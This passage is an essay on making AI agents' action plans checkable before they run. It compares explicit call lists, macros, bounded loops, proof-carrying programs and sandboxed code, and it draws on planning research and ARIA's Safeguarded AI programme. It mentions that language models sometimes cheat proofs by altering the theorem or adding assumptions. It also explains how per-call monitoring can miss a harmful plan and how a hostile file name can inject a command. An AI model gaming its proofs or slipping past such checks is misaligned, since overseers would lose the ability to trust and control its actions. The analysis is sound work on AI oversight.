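Code didn't help with customer service because each turn needed only one or two calls, one after the other. In three of the four cases, quality was the same with and without code, so banning code would not have reduced ability. It would have raised costs for project management and financial research, and lowered them for customer service. These are the companies' own figures for tasks they chose, and none measures how easily someone could check the code before running it.

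### Testing plans written as programs

Research on generalised plans gives better evidence about checking. In 2024, Tom Silver and colleagues had GPT-4 write a Python program for each of seven planning domains, such as moving cars by ferry. Each program takes any problem from its domain and outputs a list of actions. According to Stein and colleagues, the approach worked well in five of the seven domains.

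Stein and colleagues extended the method to 17 domains. In each domain, the model could use six small problems to correct its strategy and program. They then tested the program on larger problems, with 45 seconds for each. They presented each problem with its objects and facts in four different orders, and counted it as solved only if all four plans were correct. The best version solved 82 per cent of the test problems on average. In 14 domains, at least one of three attempts produced a program that solved every test problem.

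Passing every test doesn't prove that a program works on all problems, so Stein and colleagues also read the perfect programs from one version of their system. They concluded that each would solve every problem its domain's problem generator could produce. The ferry programs, for instance, work for any number of cars and places, as long as no car starts on the ferry and the goal doesn't say where the ferry should end up. The tests had therefore been reliable for these programs, most of which have a simple structure.

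A conventional search planner solved 98 per cent of the test problems with 30 minutes for each. But on problems both solved, the best programs were faster 97 per cent of the time, and their plans were only 1.1 times as long on average. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) improved such programs over many rounds by selecting for short plans. Across eight domains, its programs took about half a second per problem and scored 0.91 on a standard measure of planner performance, compared with 0.93 for leading planners.

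All of these programs output an explicit plan, which VAL can check before anyone carries it out. A mistake in a program therefore leads to a rejected plan rather than a harmful action.

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that checks each action as it builds the plan. Python programs choose one action at a time, and a small piece of surrounding code checks whether that action is possible in the current state. If it isn't, the code picks a possible one at random. The code returns a plan only when the goal holds, so every plan it returns is valid, even if the program chooses actions badly.

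This method isn't guaranteed to produce a plan. On 900 competition problems from ten domains, the programs solved 563, slightly more than the 557 of LAMA, a leading conventional planner. They solved all 90 problems in each of six domains but none in two others. Chen and colleagues then used small training problems to decide, for each domain, whether to run the program alone or combine it with search, which raised the total to 630. Some plans for transport problems cost up to 100 times as much as LAMA's, partly because the program sometimes chose unnecessary actions at random and then undid them.

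### Proving that a program always works

Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, replaced the manual reading of programs with proofs. The model GPT-5.6 Sol writes both the program and its proof in the proof language Lean. If $\mathit{solve}(s,g)$ is the action list that the program outputs for starting state $s$ and goal $g$, the theorem to prove is

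$$\forall s, g:\quad \mathrm{Allowed}(s,g) \rightarrow \mathit{solve}(s,g) \text{ can be carried out from } s \text{ and achieves } g.$$

"Allowed" stands for a list of constraints that people write for each domain. In one domain, a worker walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where some nuts need tightening. Spanners lie along the path, and each breaks after one use. The program makes the worker pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. The constraints require, among other things, that there are at least as many spanners as nuts and that the path never loops back. Without the condition on spanners, some problems would have no solution and the theorem would be false.

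Stein and colleagues obtained proofs for 12 of 13 domains. For seven, the model wrote the whole proof at once and needed at most three corrections. For the other six, it replied that a complete proof was too complicated to write in one go. They then had it sketch the proof as a series of smaller statements and prove these separately, which worked for five. In the sixth, a transport domain, the program solved every test problem but the model could not find a proof. Finding the program and its proof took between 9 and 54 minutes per domain.

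Language models sometimes get a proof accepted by cheating, for example by changing the theorem or adding an assumption that makes it trivial. Stein and colleagues therefore require the theorem to appear exactly as stated, allow only Lean's standard axioms, reject code that changes how Lean reads later code, and have a separate program recheck everything from scratch.

The rate of 12 out of 13 probably overstates how often the method would work on new domains. Stein and colleagues left out two of the earlier domains because it was hard to specify which problems have solutions, and another because models struggle to find a general plan for it. They also gave the model strategies from the earlier work and facts that stay true throughout, such as "every nut is either loose or tightened".

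### Archiving old files in four formats

Suppose an agent has to archive every file in a shared folder that nobody has modified for a year. It is 1 December 2026, and the folder contains five files:

| File | Last modified |
|---|---|
| logo | January 2023 |
| budget | March 2024 |
| minutes | October 2025 |
| notes | June 2026 |
| roster | November 2026 |

The agent has two actions. "Copy f" puts a copy of f in the archive, and requires that f is in the folder and that the archive has no file of that name. "Delete f" removes f from the folder, and requires that f is there. The goal is that the three old files are in the archive and no longer in the folder, while the two newer files are still in the folder.

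As a list of calls, the plan is:

```
copy(logo);    delete(logo)
copy(budget);  delete(budget)
copy(minutes); delete(minutes)
```

A validator can step through the six calls and confirm that each is possible and that the goal holds at the end.

With a macro, the plan becomes:

```
archive(f) = copy(f); delete(f)
   requires: f is in the folder and not in the archive
   result:   f is in the archive and not in the folder

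archive(logo); archive(budget); archive(minutes)
```

The checker computes the macro's combined preconditions and effects and compares them with the stated ones. It can do this once for all files, because neither action depends on any file but f. The check would fail if the deletion came first, because a file must still be in the folder to be copied. The macro only halves the number of calls, because the plan must still name every file.

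A loop over a fixed listing is shorter:

```
for f in [logo, budget, minutes, notes, roster]:
    if modified(f) < 1 December 2025:
        archive(f)
```

Because the plan includes the file listing and its dates, a checker can work out in advance which files pass the test and expand the loop into the original six calls.

Unrestricted code might look like this:

```
for f in find_files("/shared"):
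    if age_in_days(f) > 365:
        run("mv " + f + " /archive")
```

This code is as short as the loop over a listing, and it works on the five files. But if it finds two old files with the same name in different subfolders, the second will overwrite the first in the archive, and the first will be lost. A file name that contains a system command could also cause the computer to run that command. Anthropic warns developers about this kind of risk in code that uses text from outside sources.

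For a folder of 50,000 files, 40,000 of them old, the formats compare as follows:

| Format | What the planner writes | What a checker can establish before execution |
|---|---|---|
| List of calls | 80,000 calls | every call is possible and the goal is reached |
| Macro | one definition and 40,000 calls | the same |
| Loop over a fixed listing | three lines, one definition and a listing of 50,000 files | the same |
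| Unrestricted code | three lines | in general, only which tools and folders the code can reach |

One can still prove some unrestricted programs correct, but no checker can do so for all of them.

A plan that is valid in a model may still fail in the world. For example, someone might edit the minutes after the agent lists the folder, and the plan would then archive a file that is in use. To prevent this, the loop can recheck each file just before archiving it, and skip and report any that have changed. The goal must then be to archive or report every old file. With 40,000 old files, there are $2^{40{,}000}$ possible combinations of changed and unchanged files. But what happens to one file doesn't affect the others, so the checker only has to consider two cases for each, or 80,000 in total.

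### Explicit lists only

An explicit list needs the simplest checker, and it shows exactly which actions someone is approving. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls as the default for actions that change something or need approval, to keep clear what the user has authorised. But the agent makes these calls one at a time, so a rule that only required direct calls would let people approve each action without being able to check that the actions together reach the goal. To make that check possible, the agent has to submit the complete list before it starts.

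The main objection is that an agent with a fixed list can respond to unexpected events only by stopping and submitting a new list. This is acceptable for an agent archiving files but not for a robot that is about to drop a box.

Length is a smaller problem than the theory might suggest. Some planning problems have only exponentially long plans, but nobody could carry those out anyway. Chen and colleagues point out that agents often work on families of problems with a structure that makes them easy to solve, and worst-case results need not describe typical plans. A validator can check 80,000 calls very quickly, but having a language model write them is more expensive. At 20 tokens per call, the list would take 1.6 million tokens and cost $48 at GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price. A long list is also hard for people to read, so someone who has to approve the archiving would learn more from the three-line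 loop than from 80,000 correct calls.

### Macros and bounded loops

Macros and bounded loops keep plans short enough for people to read. Such plans can be validated in polynomial time if effects are fixed and every loop runs over a list supplied with the plan. Even if actions depend on the current state, a checker can simulate the whole plan from a known starting state, provided the total number of steps has a modest limit.

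Many plans that language models write already have nearly this form. Stein and colleagues found that most of the perfect programs for their planning domains consist mainly of a loop over the facts in the goal. The loop's body contains the steps for achieving one fact, with conditions such as whether a truck is already where the package is. Larger problems just need more passes. Anthropic's examples of tool use include a loop over five sales regions and a search through three server locations that stops at the first working one.

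A planner can often replace an open-ended loop with a bounded one. For example, it can change "retry until the server responds" to "retry at most three times, then report a failure". OpenAI's suggested instructions for models already include a limit on retries and a clear way to report failure.

The restriction would still exclude some correct and useful programs, as the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier does. A language model can easily rewrite a rejected program, but some tasks don't fit the format. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault, for example, cannot list the files it will need before it has read the first ones. None of the experiments above compares bounded loops with unrestricted code, so they don't show how much ability agents would lose. CodeAct's gain of up to 20 per cent doesn't measure this loss, because Wang and colleagues compared code with single calls, and some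 of the gain may come from simple loops and passing results between tools.

### Programs with attached proofs

A proof can cover every problem in a family, whatever its size, and the planner can use any program it can prove correct. Stein and colleagues' results show that language models can now meet this requirement in well-defined domains. The trade-off theorem implies that some correct plans will have no short proof, but all of Stein and colleagues' proofs were short enough for a model to write in under an hour.

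Describing the world is the harder part. A formal model for the archiving program would have to cover file names, links, permissions, full disks and other users. It is unclear what such a model would contain for an agent that answers customers' emails.

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general version of this requirement in 2024, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification. The requirement therefore applies to the plan's effects, and the plan can have any format the verifier can analyse. Their paper describes a research programme, not a finished system.

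Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea with £59 million. ARIA described the original aim as combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

The programme has since dropped its plan to choose a team to develop the machine-learning methods it needed. In November, ARIA (2025) explained that this was because several new AI models in a row had exceeded expectations at software research, and the programme's leaders thought it more likely than not that they would select no team. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes the goal as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems they control. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* divides the work into tools for writing and reviewing formal models,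 and applications of those tools. The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

The planned tools include a shared platform that stores world models and specifications and checks proofs. Requiring AI planners to attach proofs to their plans would take something like this, because most organisations could not build a formal model of their own systems from scratch. But the platform is still in development, and its published aims are not evidence that it can handle a general-purpose agent's plans.

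### Any code, with tests and monitoring

Unrestricted code with safeguards is close to what the companies offer now. It limits the planner's ability least, and testing can work well, as it did for the programs that Stein and colleagues later confirmed by hand.

The safeguards mostly limit what a program can access. OpenAI runs each program in an isolated environment with no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other programs. The program can affect the outside world only through tools the developer has enabled. If the developer offers only "copy" and "delete", the archiving program can no longer run a command hidden in a file name. But the language still has ordinary loops and conditions, so it isn't much easier to predict what a program will do with those tools.

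Developers monitor the program when it calls tools. In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, the program pauses when it calls a tool that the developer's own software runs, and continues when it receives the result. During the pause, the developer can check or refuse the call. For example, a "delete" tool could remove a file only if the archive contains an identical copy, which would prevent the loss of files with the same name. OpenAI advises developers to check permissions for every call and require approval for high-impact actions, even if the call comes from a program.

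Monitoring can miss a mistake because each call may look harmless on its own. If the program uses a limit of 36 days instead of 365, every deletion still has a matching copy in the archive, so the tool allows it. By the time someone notices that current files are missing, the program may have moved thousands of them. Archiving is easy to reverse, unlike sending emails or making payments. Checking the whole plan would have found the mistake before the first file moved.

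### Code that writes a checkable plan

An agent can work out a plan in one format and submit it in another. An organisation can let the agent use any code to collect information and still require an explicit list of the actions that would change something.

OpenAI's documentation recommends a similar division. In its example, a program looks up a product's stock and customer demand, then calculates the shortage. The instructions forbid the program to change anything. The model then uses a direct call to request approval before any change to the inventory.

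For the shared folder, unrestricted code would search for old files and output the 80,000 calls. A validator would check the calls, and a simple program would carry them out. The language model only has to write a few lines of code, so the list takes almost no work to produce. If the search code has a bug, such as the wrong age limit, the validator rejects the list because it would remove files that must be kept under the goal. Generalised planners that produce Python programs already work this way. Their results suggest that requiring an explicit list at the end need not reduce what a planner can do, at least when the whole problem is known in advance.

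An agent that has to discover things along the way can submit its plan in stages. Each stage is a list or a bounded loop that ends in a state where it is safe to stop, and the agent plans the next stage after seeing the results. This adds a delay at every stage, and validating each stage does not show that the agent will eventually reach the goal. It also requires safe stopping points. A vehicle in traffic has few, so its controller needs either a proof or constant monitoring.

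The person who approves the archiving still won't read 80,000 calls, but they can read the goal that the validator checked the calls against. That goal has to mention the files that should stay. If it only says that the old files must end up in the archive, a plan that also deletes the notes and the roster will pass.
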